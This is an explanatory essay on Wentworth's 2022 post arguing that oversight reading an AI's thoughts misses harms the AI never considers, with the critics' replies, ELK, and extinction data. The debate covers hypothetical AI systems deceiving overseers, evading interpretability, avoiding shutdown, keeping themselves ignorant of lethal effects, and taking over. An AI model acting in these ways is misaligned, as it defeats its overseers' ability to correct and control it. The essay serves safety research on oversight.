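# Wentworth's "Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts the AI Does Not Think"

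## From the fusion generator scenario to the post of August 2022

"Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts the AI Does Not Think" is a post that John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, published on the forum LessWrong on 12 August 2022. It concerns plans to keep advanced AI safe by having someone monitor the AI's thoughts and step in when they turn dangerous. Wentworth argued that an AI could wipe out humanity as a side effect of some other project, without ever thinking about harming people. Someone reading its thoughts would find nothing alarming and would have to work out the consequences of its plan on their own. The post is a few hundred words long, and its 50 comments are together many times longer.

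Filan (2022) introduced Wentworth as an independent alignment researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from that May. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Abstraction here means using a few facts in place of many details. Wentworth's example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* is a gas. Its energy, volume and particle count are about all that helps predict its behavior, because chaotic motion soon erases all other information about where the molecules started. He publishes most of his work on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

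Oversight means checking an AI's outputs, plans or internal reasoning in order to stop harmful actions. The overseer can be a person, a team or another AI system. Some overseers see only the finished answer. Others can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. That text is easy to read, but the model may have reached its answer some other way. Interpretability tries to get around this by reading what a neural network represents and computes directly from its internal workings. No existing method reads everything, but Wentworth assumes the overseer has complete and accurate access, so an AI that hides its reasoning is a separate worry.

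### The fusion generator scenario

The idea goes back to a story Wentworth told in 2020. A user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language models of the day, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that could be built in a garage and power a house. GPT-N's design works as promised, the delighted user puts the plans online, and the world soon has cheap, clean electricity.

The design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have said so if asked, but the user never asked, so GPT-N had no reason to bring it up. Now that the plans are public, someone will eventually notice, and then anyone with a garage will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead.

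Wentworth concluded that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a person asking the right question. He argued that more care from the user would not be enough, for several reasons. Publishing information is irreversible, so the user gets no second try. People want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, which are also the problems whose dangers they are least likely to spot. And designers can remove a hazard permanently, but if they leave it to users, it can cause an accident every time someone uses the product. He compared AI with a table saw, which a manufacturer can build to stop when the blade touches skin.

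If the principle were applied strictly, every possible AI system would fail it, because designers are also people who must think of the right hazards. Wentworth conceded this, but thought it much better for designers to ask the right questions once than for every user to ask them every time.

One commenter objected that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to catch them, and saw no reason why the trend should stop at AI. Another thought the story had little to do with alignment, because GPT-N does what its user wants and the trouble comes from a dangerous technology becoming available to everyone. This second objection points to a difference between the 2020 story and the later post. In the story, people build the bombs and the AI could have warned them, whereas in the post the AI's own project kills people, and the AI may never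 have considered whether it would.

### Lanham's proposal and Wentworth's comment

Wentworth first made the post's argument in a comment on a research plan by Tamera Lanham, who had proposed making language models think out loud and using the written reasoning for oversight. Her plan had three parts. First, researchers would need tests to show that the written reasoning really produces the answer, which they could do by editing steps to see which ones the answer depends on. Second, they would need models that pass such tests, perhaps models with fewer layers, which can do less unwritten computation and so must rely more on the written reasoning. Third, they would need automated tools that scan the reasoning for deception or power-seeking, block the action and raise an alarm. Lanham hoped that the approach would catch bad reasoning before it led to bad behaviour, but warned that training a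 model to pass such a scan might only teach it to disguise its reasoning.

Wentworth replied in a comment on 4 August 2022 that he saw a barrier to "the entire class of overseer-based strategies". He reused most of the rest of the comment in the post eight days later, some of it word for word, including the guess about extinctions discussed below. Both link back to the fusion generator scenario. Wentworth added the title, a blunt statement of the problem at the top, and the example of an extinct Hawaiian plant. He left out a paragraph about the obvious remedy of asking the AI whether its plan will kill people, which he had dismissed in the comment as a patch for one harm among countless others.

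Lanham did not dispute the barrier, but answered that she was targeting a different failure, in which models reason in ways people would disapprove of, such as planning to preserve themselves or gain power. The failure Wentworth described did not seem to her to depend on such reasoning. Her method might help with it indirectly by making models more transparent in general, but she had never offered it as a solution to every problem.

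This seems right, and it limits Wentworth's argument. The argument is a reason not to treat a clean transcript as proof that a plan is safe, though Lanham had not proposed treating it as proof. It gives no reason to stop monitoring an AI's thoughts.

A commenter in the same thread suggested giving the AI many examples of situations in which it ought to consider human welfare, until it does so in every situation. Wentworth put the chance of that working at around 10%.

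### The argument step by step

The post is informal. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A powerful AI will carry out some large project that changes the environment people live in.
2. Large changes to an environment tend to kill what lives there unless somebody takes care to prevent it.
3. The AI takes no such care, because human survival plays no part in its project.
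4. So the project kills people as a side effect (a consequence that is neither the goal nor a means to it), and the AI need not think about their deaths at any point.
5. An overseer who reads the AI's thoughts can find only thoughts that the AI has.
6. So the overseer will learn of the danger only by predicting the plan's effects without the AI's help.
7. The plan is too complicated for the overseer to do that.
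8. Therefore the overseer raises no alarm, and the plan goes ahead.

Wentworth's own text stops at the sixth step. He called the plan "presumably-very-complicated" and left the rest to the reader. His examples of projects were self-replicating machines, computers that give off enormous waste heat, getting rid of oxygen because it rusts things, and again a fusion generator.

The fifth step, which gives the post its title, is true by definition, because no instrument can read a thought that the AI does not have. It is a useful reminder for anyone who expects interpretability to settle the matter, but it contains no information about AI. The argument depends on two other claims, which could be false.

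One is that the AI need not represent humans, meaning that nothing in its planning has to stand for people or what happens to them. This is a stronger condition than a lack of malice. An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep close track of them, if only because they can switch machines off, and an overseer could then read those thoughts. Commenters mainly disputed whether a dangerous AI could do without such thoughts.

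The other claim is that the overseer cannot foresee the effects, and the 2020 story and the 2022 post describe different difficulties. In the story, nobody asks about bombs, though anyone who did would have had the answer in a minute. In the post, the plan is so complicated that even an overseer who worries about the right thing may be unable to tell whether it will happen. A longer list of questions, or an AI that answers them honestly, might help with the first difficulty. The second is harder because the overseer might have no way to check the answers.

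Wentworth also shifted between a stronger and a weaker version of his thesis. Early in the post he predicted that the overseer "won't see" the fatal AI thinking about killing people. Later he wrote only that there "wouldn't necessarily" be a moment when the AI thinks about it. The weaker version is enough to show that reading an AI's thoughts doesn't guarantee safety, but the stronger one is a prediction about how disaster would happen and needs evidence.

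### Two overseers and one design

The fusion design shows both the value and the limits of reading an AI's thoughts. Suppose two overseers stand between GPT-N and the user. The first receives only the finished plans. She can check that the parts exist and that the generator will run without poisoning the household. She can also look into weapons if she thinks to ask about them, but if she doesn't, she approves the design.

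The second overseer receives the plans together with every thought that went into them. He reads about heat, magnets, costs and what an amateur can weld, but nothing about bombs, because the request didn't call for thinking about them. He approves the design too, because even after all the extra reading he knows no more about the bomb risk than the first overseer did.

His extra reading still has some value. If GPT-N had chosen this design in order to spread weapons, he would have caught it and she would not. He might also get lucky, since a remark about why some component has to be so powerful could remind a physicist of a warhead. But that connection would come from the physicist's own knowledge, and the AI's thoughts would only prompt it.

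The example also assumes that the system doesn't use what it knows about fusion weapons when it designs the generator. A system that knows enough physics to design a fusion generator has presumably learned a good deal about fusion weapons too. If its reasoning touches on the connection even briefly, the second overseer sees it and the argument fails for this case.

### Do species die out this way?

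Wentworth offered an analogy for the stronger version of his thesis. People have driven many species to extinction, mostly without meaning to, he thought, and an AI might do the same to people. His example was the Hawaii chaff flower, *Achyranthes atollensis*, which by his account went extinct because people were building things nearby and weren't thinking about how to keep it alive.

The history is messier, though it mostly supports him. The plant was a shrub that grew on four remote specks of land at the far end of the Hawaiian chain: Kure, Midway, Laysan, and Pearl and Hermes. What Is Missing?'s *Hairy Wikstroemia*, a web page headed with another plant's name, reproduces its entry in the Red List, the standard international register of threatened and extinct species. According to that entry, the islands where the plant was most common suffered heavily from the construction of military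 installations, and its decline came from this construction and from introduced plants and animals. The last sighting was in 1964. The specimen database Plants of Hawaiʻi has samples that a collector named Long took on Kure on 14 September of that year and on Pearl and Hermes three days later, so at least one person was thinking about the plant near the end. (Botanists do not even agree that it was a species. Kew's *Achyranthes splendens var. atollensis (H.St.John) Govaerts* is an entry for an extinct variety of *Achyranthes splendens*.)

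Construction probably did not cause the chaff flower's disappearance from Laysan. *Vegetation History of Laysan Island, Northwestern Hawaiian Islands*, by Athens, Ward and Blinn, reconstructs what happened there. A German zoologist who spent three months on the island in 1896 recorded 27 plant species, including the chaff flower. Miners were already digging up guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer. Rabbits arrived around 1903 and bred unchecked until they had eaten the island almost bare. An expedition in 1923 found only four native plant species left, and the chaff flower was not among them.

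Construction can also cause a biological invasion. In *The Case Against Verbesina*, Dunn recounts that the US Navy brought bulldozers from Midway to Kure in 1955 to put up a radar reflector, and that a seed of the weed *Verbesina* is believed to have come with them. Volunteers were still pulling up the weed decades later. Nothing links it to the loss of the chaff flower, but it shows that people can cause such damage while knowing little about it.

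So Wentworth chose a fair example, but one plant cannot establish a general claim, and the post's claim is very strong. Wentworth guessed that when people drive a species to extinction, they do it by changing its environment in "99+%" of cases, and that hunting accounts for the rest.

Published figures do not support this. In 2016, Céline Bellard and colleagues checked which threats the Red List gives for plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals that have died out since 1500. According to a release from the University of Adelaide, the most common threat, averaged over the five groups, was overexploitation, meaning people hunted, gathered or otherwise took too many. Alien species, which people have carried to places where they do not naturally live, came a close second. If hunting and harvesting had caused fewer than one extinction in a hundred, overexploitation could not be at the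 top of that list.

Later counts reverse the order of the two causes. Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019), in *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, found that alien species had contributed to 33% of animal extinctions (261 of 782 species) and 25% of plant extinctions (39 of 153). *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* cites the same data as showing that alien species are the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. In its 2023 assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, found that alien species play a part in 60% of recorded global extinctions and are the only driver in 16%, according to its *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems*. The newest study, by Kristen Saban and John Wiens, covers 912 species lost over the past 500 years. They attribute most of the losses to invasive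 species on islands and name habitat destruction as the main threat today, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*.

Most of this evidence supports Wentworth. He counted introduced predators, competitors and parasites as environmental change, so the rabbits of Laysan count, as bulldozers do. It is reasonable to conclude that environmental change in his broad sense is behind most recorded extinctions, but the evidence does not establish his figure of "99+%". The percentages cannot simply be added up, because many species faced several threats at once. IPBES's two figures imply that 44% of recorded extinctions involved alien species together with other causes.

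*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* lists alien species, habitat loss and overexploitation as the major drivers of bird extinctions since 1500, often acting together. It describes an example in Hawaii, where pigs root about in the forest and alter it, the altered forest suits introduced mosquitoes, and the mosquitoes carry avian malaria and avian pox to the native birds. This illustrates Wentworth's seventh step better than the chaff flower does. An overseer with perfect access to the mind of whoever first brought pigs ashore would have read about pigs, but would have needed to know about mosquitoes and malaria to protect the birds.

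Hunting fits the analogy much less well, quite apart from the percentage. Wentworth could fairly say that hunters seldom set out to exterminate a species. They want meat, hides, or money, and the extinction is a by-product. In that sense, even species hunted to extinction died out by accident. Something close to his figure might be right if it referred only to intentions, but none of these studies measures them.

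But hunters do think about their prey. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reviews the evidence that people of the last ice age sought out large game, including mammoths in northern Siberia, were skilled and efficient at killing it, and killed more than the herds could sustain. A mammoth hunter had to know where the animals went, what frightened them and where to put the spear. An overseer reading that hunter's thoughts would find many about killing mammoths, though no plan to drive them extinct. An overseer whose job was to protect mammoths would have stopped the hunt because of those thoughts.

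Wentworth's argument therefore requires that the people causing an extinction not think of the victims at all, as the men who built the radar reflector presumably never thought of the chaff flower. It is not enough that they didn't intend to exterminate them. Extinctions through overexploitation are far from rare, and they don't fit this description because people have the species in mind while harming it. *Prevalence of sustainable and unsustainable use of wild species* finds that deliberate use by people also adds to the danger for 28–29% of surviving species that are threatened or nearly so.

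The same distinction applies to AI. An AI that wants something people have, such as their power stations, money or labour, is like the hunter. It has to think about people to get what it wants, and an overseer who can read those thoughts has a chance to object. An AI that merely works where people live is like the Navy on Kure. The extinction record contains many cases of both kinds, so it supports Wentworth's weaker thesis, that catastrophe is possible without a telltale thought, but it does not show that an AI would usually cause one that way.

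## August 2022: must a dangerous AI think about the people it harms?

Wentworth's main critics doubted that an AI could become dangerous without ever thinking about the people it harms. They did not dispute that an overseer cannot read a thought the AI never has. Most of their exchanges with him appear under the Alignment Forum copy of *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), which he posted as johnswentworth.

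Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the highest-rated reply. Shlegeris argued that people do not want an AI to gain power over them, so they will set up various ways of noticing if it tries. If an AI gains a great deal of power anyway and nobody notices, the most obvious explanation is that it was trying to keep them from noticing, and it could hardly do that without thinking about what they would notice. An overseer with full access to the AI's thoughts could read those thoughts.

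Shlegeris accepted that a powerful enough AI could harm people without thinking about their resistance, just as people can build a house where ants live without thinking about the ants' resistance, even if the whole colony resists together. But he thought this was a much less likely route to disaster than deliberate deception.

Shlegeris also thought the post seemed to mix up two claims, though he doubted that Wentworth believed both. One is that an AI will kill people because they stand in the way of something it wants, not out of malice. Shlegeris mostly agreed with that. The other is that an AI will gain power by accident while doing something else, which he thought was probably false.

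The extinction analogy makes it easy to confuse having no malice toward people with being able to ignore them. The Navy had no malice toward the plants of Kure, but it also didn't need to gain power over them, because it landed with bulldozers. An AI starts out on computers that belong to other people, who can switch it off. Its lack of malice doesn't explain how it would reach a position where it could ignore them.

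Shlegeris's objection is weaker when the AI doesn't need to gain power for itself. In the fusion generator story, no one attempts a takeover, so safeguards against one would not be triggered.

### How large a gap?

Wentworth replied that his view "definitely" depended on how powerful the AI was. He expected AI to be so much more capable than people that it could ignore them, and he didn't think this required a very high level of capability. He imagined himself in a policy dispute with a few dozen people whose IQs are around 85. They hold a meeting or two and, if they are unusually competent, organise a small protest. Meanwhile he learns how the relevant office works, reads the laws, identifies the one or two officials who matter and goes to persuade them. He never has to think about the protesters, because the officials aren't paying attention to them either.

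Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, broadly agreed with Shlegeris and joked that Wentworth must be picturing an AI strapped to a rocket. This time Wentworth said that the crux was not really how powerful the AI is. He said his idea applies even to very mildly superhuman AIs, and already to the gap between the most and least intelligent people, or between modern and premodern people. So the dispute is still about how much of a lead an AI needs before it can ignore people, and Wentworth thought a small one was enough.

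The protesters do not show this, because unlike overseers, they can't read Wentworth's thoughts or stop him. If he needed their signatures, he would think about them a lot. His winning strategy also consists almost entirely of thinking about people. Someone reading his mind would learn little about the protesters but could follow his whole plan for the officials. Whoever controls the AI's computers is more like an official than a protester.

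Another commenter pointed out that ants are harmless partly because they are physically weak. People have to think about a strong animal even if they can subdue it easily, and an AI would likewise have to think about humanity, which could bomb its server farm. Wentworth answered that someone building a dam needn't think about the bears in the valley. The bears have to leave when the forest floods, but they will never work out that the dam caused the flood, so they won't knock it down. He expected people to be in a similar position. They might notice that something was badly wrong, but some would blame the AI, others would blame a hundred other things, and others would insist that only the AI could save them. To convey the mood, he quoted a story in which a civil war in Brazil, an unusually nasty flu and the melting of the Antarctic ice cap distract everyone until the food supply collapses.

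The commenter reasonably replied that if an AI has designed its plan to be that confusing, it has modelled people and is trying to deceive them. If it plans as though people did not exist, the commenter argued, it has no reason to start a civil war in Brazil. It would get resources in a much simpler way, such as building a server farm, and people would see it. Wentworth had mentioned that the AI in the story is trying to kill everyone, which makes the story a poor illustration of his thesis. Another commenter added that physical limits on computing rule out simulating the world atom by atom, so an AI could win only by understanding people.

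The bears also differ from Wentworth's overseer in that she has read all of the builder's thoughts. She knows that there will be a dam and where it will stand, though she may not know that dams flood forests. The analogy therefore supports his claim that overseers can't predict what a complicated plan will do, but not his claim that they would have no idea where to aim the bombs.

### Can a planner leave people out?

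Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, argued that an AI would know that people were likely to resist a takeover and had safeguards against one, and that however clever it was, it would have to work out how to overcome them. Sotala added that people have so much influence on the world, and are such a useful resource, that it would be very odd for a superintelligence to settle on a plan for taking over the world without once considering them.

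Wentworth guessed that people would not resist meaningfully, and that the AI would "(implicitly)" know this. People would be outraged if it tried to replace the President, but he thought that such positions carry little real power and that an AI wants control over low-level outcomes that most people don't track. He cited *total horse takeover*, an essay on what it means to control something. The essay points out that a rider who had to command every muscle of a horse would make it fall over, and suggests that extra controls help only someone with the information and computing capacity to know how to use them. Wentworth's AI would presumably have more of both than any rider.

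But he also conceded that an AI might well want to work with people and use them, and in that case Sotala seems to be right. Such an AI is in the mammoth hunter's position, and even an implicit judgement that people won't resist is a judgement about people. Still, an overseer who read these thoughts might not be alarmed. A logistics manager thinks about drivers without thinking about how to harm them, and an AI's thoughts about people might look just as dull. Sotala's argument shows that the AI would think about people at some point, which is less than Shlegeris needs to show.

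Donald Hobson, another commenter, argued that a superhuman AI should be very good at tracking the consequences of its actions. In the post's example of removing the oxygen, the AI doesn't set out to wipe out humanity, but Hobson argued that it would have humanity's death on its list of side effects, along with many that no person would think of. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent with unlimited computing power, would track every consequence. Hobson expected a real machine, which can't track them all, to track any that might be important.

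Wentworth's whole reply was "Lazy data structures." A lazy program computes a value only when it needs it. For instance, it can store the rule for an infinite list and compute only the entries it uses. An agent could treat the world the same way. Suppose its total score is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on, where each X is a part of the world. If a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare its options by computing f(X₃) for each and ignoring the other terms. Wentworth thinks people do something like this. He values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai but never needs to think about that person, because his actions have no predictable effect there.

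Removing the oxygen, however, affects everyone in Mumbai. The AI can leave their deaths out of its calculation only if they make no difference to its score. Even if no term in the sum stands for human life, other terms could depend on whether people are alive, since people run the power stations, repair the machines and can switch the AI off. Hobson made much the same point in his answer. The AI has to work out how human extinction would affect what it wants, unless it has a rule general enough to cover the case, and it would have to find that rule without first considering cases like this one.

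Laziness can therefore keep a competent AI from thinking about human deaths only if the AI neither needs people nor has anything to fear from them, so the argument again depends on the size of the gap. A sloppier AI might overlook how those deaths affect its own project, but a planner that often misses things that matter to its project is less likely to succeed at anything so large.

### Why not take the easy plan?

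In the main argument, Shah asks why the AI would choose the kind of plan that gets past people at all. The argument does not depend on how much attention a planner pays to consequences. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. People oversee the computers on which a misaligned AI runs, and they can turn it off.
2. Some of the easiest plans open to the AI, such as asking people for more information or resources, would reveal that it is misaligned. People would then turn it off.
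3. An AI that succeeds must therefore have passed over these plans in favour of others that take more effort and reveal nothing.
4. It may have done so because it reasoned that people would notice and turn it off. In that case it is thinking about how to deceive them, and an overseer can read the thought.
5. Or the easy plans may never have occurred to it, because its heuristics (the rules of thumb by which it comes up with plans) are so good. But training selected those heuristics for some reason, which in this situation must amount to "these plans are bad because the humans will turn you off". Overseers can hope to notice that during training.

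Shah conceded that the people overseeing the training might not be smart enough to notice. He was also more sympathetic to Wentworth's claim in the case of an AI loose on the internet, running on computers nobody oversees, though he thought people probably wouldn't let this happen by default.

Wentworth at first meant the argument to cover only mildly superhuman AIs. He then dropped the restriction because the argument is about which plans exist, not how clever the planner is. A cleverer AI can think of more plans, but the easy ones are still there. This is mostly convincing, since having to avoid alarming anyone is an extra requirement, which usually makes a plan harder. But the argument also works only if the revealing plans stay easier. If an AI could build whatever it needed in an afternoon, asking people and waiting for their approval might be slower, and it would skip the request just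 to save time.

One commenter doubted that an AI would reveal anything by asking for resources. Companies will often hear from an AI that it lacks the means to solve a problem, and those that supply the means will profit. Shah replied with an imaginary conversation in which developers ask an AI to cure cancer and it asks for another computing cluster. When they ask why, it says it needs to work out how to make a pathogen that wipes out humanity, and they shut it down. Shah wrote that if the AI had lied at that point, it would probably have been thinking about how to deceive them.

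The commenter thought it more likely that the AI would offer a list of 10,000 unanswered questions in biology. In Shah's continuation, the developers accept this and hand over the cluster. The AI then returns with the DNA sequence of a deadly pathogen and recommends releasing it into the air, because this would quickly kill everyone who has cancer or could get it. The developers shut the AI down at that stage instead.

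The conversation is a caricature, but it shows the strength of Shah's argument. An AI that is merely indifferent to people has no reason to keep its bad ideas subtle. It should propose blatantly murderous plans about as readily as subtly harmful ones, and the first blatant one would end the project. If the developers only ever receive the subtle ones, something must be filtering out the rest.

The commenter's last example is harder to dismiss. An AI finds that doctors overrate their own judgement and ignore its recommendations, so patients die unnecessarily. It proposes an online course to teach doctors why they should listen. The proposal is reasonable and might save lives, but it also shifts a little power from people to the AI, and the commenter expected economic pressure to reward many such shifts until AIs ran without supervision. Shah agreed that this was more realistic than Wentworth's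 scenario, but pointed out that it was a different one. Unlike Wentworth's AI, which doesn't think about people at all, this one considers how doctors respond to its advice.

### Harms that people would not notice

Wentworth gave his best answer to someone else, who had argued that an AI's plans must withstand people's attempts to disrupt them, or people will turn it off. Wentworth replied that a murder spree would get him "turned off" too, but that he mostly searches for things to do in a way that never brings one up, rather than considering it and deciding against it. An AI could search in the same way, leaving out whatever people find obviously bad and would punish. At first glance, even through interpretability tools, it would look like an AI that works as intended. But its search would still include harms that people wouldn't notice, or wouldn't understand until much later. The AI would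 have no reason to avoid these harms or deceive anyone about them, because to it they are no different from things that people don't mind.

This largely answers the last step of Shah's argument. Wentworth can accept that training steers the AI away from plans that would get it turned off, and still explain why overseers might see this happening and not be concerned. They would see an AI learning not to do things that people object to, which is what they were training it for. The same point also explains why only the obscure harms get through.

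But it narrows his claim considerably. People would object to losing their oxygen as soon as they heard of the plan, so that idea should drop out of the search along with the murder spree. That leaves harm that people fail to recognise even when they see the plan. The argument then depends much more on the overseers' ignorance than on gaps in the AI's thinking.

Even the narrower claim depends on how the AI rejects plans. It might reject any plan that would kill people. To do that, it has to work out whether they would die, so an overseer could read that thought, and the AI drops the plans it recognises as fatal. Or it might reject only plans that resemble ones humans have punished before, so an unfamiliar way of killing everyone could get through. Wentworth's argument requires the AI to work in this cruder way. His comparison of the AI with himself doesn't quite support that, because he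 would presumably stop if he learned halfway through a project that it was going to kill someone.

One commenter suggested that overseers could check whether an AI is trying to keep people alive while it pursues its goal, since they could probably detect the absence of this aim as reliably as they could detect a desire to kill people. A user called lc agreed that this would address Wentworth's concern, but worried that an AI might sincerely protect people during a closely monitored test and change its goals afterwards.

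Another, more mundane difficulty is that most useful work involves no thoughts about human survival, so an overseer who raised the alarm whenever they were absent would raise it for most projects. She would have to judge which projects are big enough to need such a check. That is still much easier than predicting everything a project will do, and Wentworth gives no reason to think she couldn't do it.

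### A fact about the world

Shlegeris and Shah both expected that an AI which has to get around people will have thoughts, or a training history, that give it away. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, questioned this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argued that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and the operators have built a machine that is good at exploiting useful facts in general. As the AI learns more general ways of thinking, these will tend to combine in ways that exploit this fact, even if none of them looks deceptive on its own.

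A driver who always takes the fastest road might avoid a police checkpoint without ever thinking about the police, because the checkpoint causes a queue that slows the road. Nobody reading the driver's thoughts would find a plan to evade the police. Shah had allowed for an AI that reasons about being turned off, and for one whose training has already steered it away from the easy plans. Soares's thesis suggests that ordinary problem-solving could steer an AI away from those plans while it works.

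This worry differs from Wentworth's, whose AI doesn't need to get around anybody. Someone who thinks people will put up a serious fight, and therefore rejects Wentworth's view of the capability gap, could still accept what Soares wrote. Soares supported it with an invented example whose details he called unlikely, so it illustrates the possibility but doesn't show how often to expect it. An overseer with complete access would at least see the driver turn off and the reason for it, but she would have to know about the checkpoint to understand what the driver had avoided.

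## After August 2022: can overseers ask about harms nobody has considered?

An overseer can question an AI as well as watch it, and a question can make the AI think about something it would otherwise have ignored. In the thread under johnswentworth's post, Shlegeris suggested asking the AI whether it is unaligned, whether it or some other AI will end up disempowering people if this one keeps running, and whether people will be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed. He added that overseers could ask every five minutes if necessary.

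Shlegeris thought that a misaligned AI could often answer these questions correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident. A wrong answer would then probably be deliberate, and an overseer with full access could see the decision to lie. A truthful answer would be even more useful, because people could ask an AI that admitted to being unaligned how to build an aligned one. Shlegeris also expected companies and governments to be far more willing to slow down if an AI was telling them to turn it off.

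This is a good answer to the post as Wentworth wrote it, because a direct question from the overseer might lead the AI to work out whether people will die, even if its project doesn't require it to.

### Why asking might fail

Wentworth first said that he imagined nobody asking. Ramana Kumar, another commenter, found this unlikely and wanted a version of the argument aimed at a serious safety effort based on scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided, often with help from other AIs. Wentworth then separated three failures:

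- Nobody asks, mainly because organisations of more than ten people are dysfunctional by default.
- The AI's answer doesn't report what it knows, because nobody knows how to train an AI to turn the literal meaning of a question into a query to its own model of the world.
- Nobody knows what to ask. Wentworth considered this one the closest to his post.

The claim that nobody would ask is implausible. Wentworth agreed in the same thread that people would use a robust and reasonably efficient method for getting an AI to report what it knows, since it would be worth a lot of money. A company that paid for such a method would presumably use it to ask questions.

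To show how an answer can fail to report what the AI knows, Wentworth imagined somebody typing Shlegeris's question about outcomes into GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that continues whatever text it receives. The model predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that this is all it is doing. The boss concludes that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, even though the answer has nothing to do with what will happen. Wentworth compared this with finding a variable named "will_kill_humans" in an old-fashioned AI program, seeing that it is set to 99% false, and feeling reassured.

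Shlegeris agreed about GPT-3 but disagreed with Wentworth's expectation that later systems would fail in the same general way even with different training. He thought that a dangerous model that scores well with human judges on answering questions has to be thinking about deception, but he didn't have time to explain why. When someone asked him about it later, he said he expected such a model to think about deception but not to admit to it, so overseers would still need a way to read its thoughts.

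A 2023 post arguing that researchers are confused when they sort alignment failures into "outer" and "inner" ones takes much the same view. It says in passing that the AI deceives people in the vast majority of catastrophic scenarios, and refers readers to a forum discussion that appears to be this one. In that case it cites the thread for the critics' side. (A 2025 taxonomy of hidden reasoning in language models also links to Wentworth's post.)

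### Gao's three cases

Kumar pointed out that researchers already had a name, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), for the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Wentworth replied that ELK was "very much asking the right questions". Leo Gao, another commenter, distinguished three ways an AI could cause human extinction, which showed how much of the concern raised in the post a solution to ELK would address.

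In one, the AI intends the harm because it serves a further aim, such as preventing its own shutdown, and it tries to evade interpretability and oversight. In another, the AI foresees extinction as a side effect and doesn't care. Gao considered this case equivalent to ELK, since the AI has the information and people need to get it out of the AI. In the last, the AI doesn't realise that its plan will kill people, so it has nothing to report.

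The table applies three remedies to these cases. Forecasting here means the AI's own predictions of what its plan will do.

| Case | Reading the AI's thoughts | Solving ELK | Better forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intended | Helps, because the plan includes the harm | Helps, if the method works on an AI that resists it | Adds little, because the AI already knows |
| Harm foreseen but ignored | Helps, if the overseer finds the prediction and understands it | Helps, because the AI can report the prediction | Adds little, because the AI already knows |
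| Harm unforeseen | Does not help | Does not help | Helps, if the harm was foreseeable |

Gao divided the unforeseen harms into two kinds. Some happen even though the AI did its utmost to avoid hurting anyone, and he considered these mostly outside alignment because they would remain even if AI were perfectly aligned. Others happen because the AI was negligent and didn't work out an impact it could have foreseen. He put the Hawaii chaff flower in this second group. Since the AI hasn't foreseen the harm in that case, ELK, which Wentworth praised, would not help with the central example in Wentworth's own post.

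The fusion generator doesn't fit neatly into any of the cases, because GPT-N could work out the bomb risk but hasn't done so. A solution to ELK should help with the generator if somebody asks about the risk. In the chaff flower example, somebody would first have had to find out where the plant grew.

Negligence is also the easiest of these failures for overseers to correct. If the AI can predict the deaths but hasn't tried, instructing it to spend an hour predicting them might be enough. The AI would then have knowledge of the deaths, and ELK covers that case.

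Gao argued that an AI that expects people to question it and shut it down over its answers has a reason to look for plans whose lethal effects it cannot see itself. It could also try to take away people's ability to turn it off. A solution to ELK might therefore push an AI from the middle case into one of the others. An AI that deliberately kept itself ignorant would have to think about doing so, and an overseer could read that thought. But if developers train an AI by rejecting every plan it admits is dangerous, they might get one that seldom looks into dangers, even though it never thinks about keeping itself ignorant.

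### Longer lists and better questions

In his comment to Lanham, Wentworth had dismissed the obvious fix, asking about each harm that people already know to fear, as a "non-general patch". He argued that overseers won't think of all the right questions in advance, and that reading the AI's thoughts won't reveal the missing ones.

Wentworth's point is right in general, but it is weakest for the harm in his title scenario. "Will this plan kill large numbers of people?" is about an outcome, so it covers every route to that outcome. The answer is yes for removing the oxygen, for lethal waste heat and for self-replicating machines that bury the farmland. The overseer can ask it without having thought of rust. This one question would cover every example in the post in which the AI's own project kills people, if the AI can work out the answer and gives it honestly.

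Wentworth's objection is stronger against vaguer questions. He pointed out that Shlegeris's question about whether people will be happy with the outcome leaves out effects that people won't notice but would hate if they did. The overseer can reword the question to include them, and Wentworth granted that a serious effort would do better than one question made up on the spot. He still expected gaps, because someone much less intelligent than the planner usually doesn't know which parts of the plan matter.

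Overseers could also ask the AI which questions to ask. Wentworth said this was equivalent to asking it what people should do. Both requests require the AI to judge what people care about, so he thought this would work only once alignment was already solved for that system. Someone in Lanham's thread proposed having many models, some of them small and differently trained, check one another's written reasoning for harmful side effects. Wentworth answered that there was no reliable signal for training any of them. People make systematic errors when they rate answers, and training on their ratings selects for answers that exploit those errors. A model could instead be trained to imitate people, but it would then help mostly with problems that people had nearly solved themselves.

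Later in 2022, Wentworth made a related point about the fusion generator in reply to a reader, who had observed that even the right question is useless if the AI says the design is safe and nobody can evaluate its reasons. Wentworth agreed that this alone was enough to cause failure, and added that acting on malicious advice just once could permanently end people's chance to correct their mistakes.

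But equating the two requests goes too far, because an overseer can often recognise a good question without trusting its source. If GPT-N had given its user a list that included "Could someone turn this into a bomb?", he would have seen at once why it mattered, whatever GPT-N's values were. He couldn't have told whether the list was complete, but that one question would have been enough to change how the story ended.

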